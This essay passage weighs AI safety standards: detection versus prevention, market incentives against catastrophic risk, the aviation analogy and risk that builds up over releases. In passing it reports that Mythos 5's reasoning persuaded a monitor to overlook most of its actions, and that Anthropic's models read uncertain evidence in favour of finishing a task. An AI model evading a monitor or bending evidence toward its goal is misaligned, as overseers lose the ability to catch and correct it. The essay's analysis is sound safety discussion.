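Developers can also work on the third factor. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention for the most dangerous uses. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs it to comply only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. Small chances of detection add up over many attempts, by the same formula as small failure rates. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, 50 attempts will all go unnoticed only about 0.5% of the time.

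That calculation also assumes independence, but an argument that fools a monitor once will probably fool it again. In one incident, Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded a monitor to overlook nearly all of the model's actions. Detection also has to come early enough for someone to act on it.

*The Alignment Trap* argues that as AI systems become more capable, the required level of safety approaches perfection and safety becomes harder to verify. The first claim is right if a system's power to do harm grows with its abilities. But developers can keep the required standard lower by limiting what a capable system can access. These limits also make the system less useful, so developers will be tempted to relax them.

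### Good enough to sell

The AI researcher David Krueger argues that treating alignment as all or nothing is a dangerous mistake. People who see it that way can easily conclude that the market will ensure alignment, because nobody wants to buy a system that doesn't do what they want, so companies will have to solve alignment before they can sell anything.

Krueger accepts that this is true of the level of alignment a system needs for its buyers to benefit from it. But that level may be well below the one needed to avoid a catastrophe, because the companies that release a system carry only a small part of the risk. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. On average, that is half a death among the staff of a company with 5,000 employees, and 800,000 deaths among the world's eight billion people.

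Krueger expects developers to reach the lower level first. Many of them will then release systems that are good for business but still too dangerous, and the danger will last until alignment methods catch up. Progress in alignment could therefore increase the risk for a while. A bridge that can't hold a car is harmless because the county keeps it closed. Once it can hold 25 tonnes, the county has good reason to open it, and a 30-tonne truck could then make it collapse.

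The Stoics' critics thought that an all-or-nothing view makes people undervalue progress. Krueger's complaint is nearly the opposite, that the view makes people overvalue the step of satisfying customers, because a system that does so looks fully aligned.

The argument depends on nobody else imposing a higher standard. Laws, insurers and the threat of lawsuits can make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which would bring the two levels closer. Barak agrees that demand for safety will grow as people use AI for more important work, but warns that markets and institutions adapt much more slowly than the technology changes. These pressures also work best on failures that have already happened. Customers can stop using a system that is rude or unreliable, but they have no reason to complain about one that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

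### When one failure is final

Barak compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. By the rule of three, it would take 48 million flights without a fatal accident to demonstrate a rate that low at 95% confidence. Airlines carried passengers without that evidence, and when planes crashed, investigators worked out why. Barak says it took 50 years to cut the death rate per distance traveled by a factor of roughly a hundred. This method worked because society survived each crash, terrible as it was, and could learn from it.

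If a single failure could end that process, the case for a strict standard is strong. The loss would be so large that only a tiny chance of it could be acceptable, and no feasible number of tests can show that the chance is that small. Nobody could correct the estimate after the failure. If, as Yudkowsky argued, an unstoppable system with nearly right values would produce a nearly worthless outcome, the pass mark for such a system is close to the top of the scale.

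The risk also accumulates over releases. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes such a disaster is about 18%, even though each release could have come with an accurate report that its risk was low.

A strict standard is compatible with degrees of alignment, and it doesn't have to apply to every use. A company could refuse to let a model run a power grid without supervision but still let it draft emails.

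The main objection is that holding back also does harm, because people lose whatever good the system would have done, and less careful developers may go ahead anyway. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. Yet every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can use the same argument, which includes no point at which they should stop.

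Companies can deal with this by choosing the stopping point in advance. According to Mowshowitz, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and he has a point, because a rule written two years ago may test for the wrong thing. But a company that decides case by case, with a finished model and competitors close behind, will find it easy to interpret uncertain evidence in favor of going ahead, as Anthropic's own models did when they had a task to finish.
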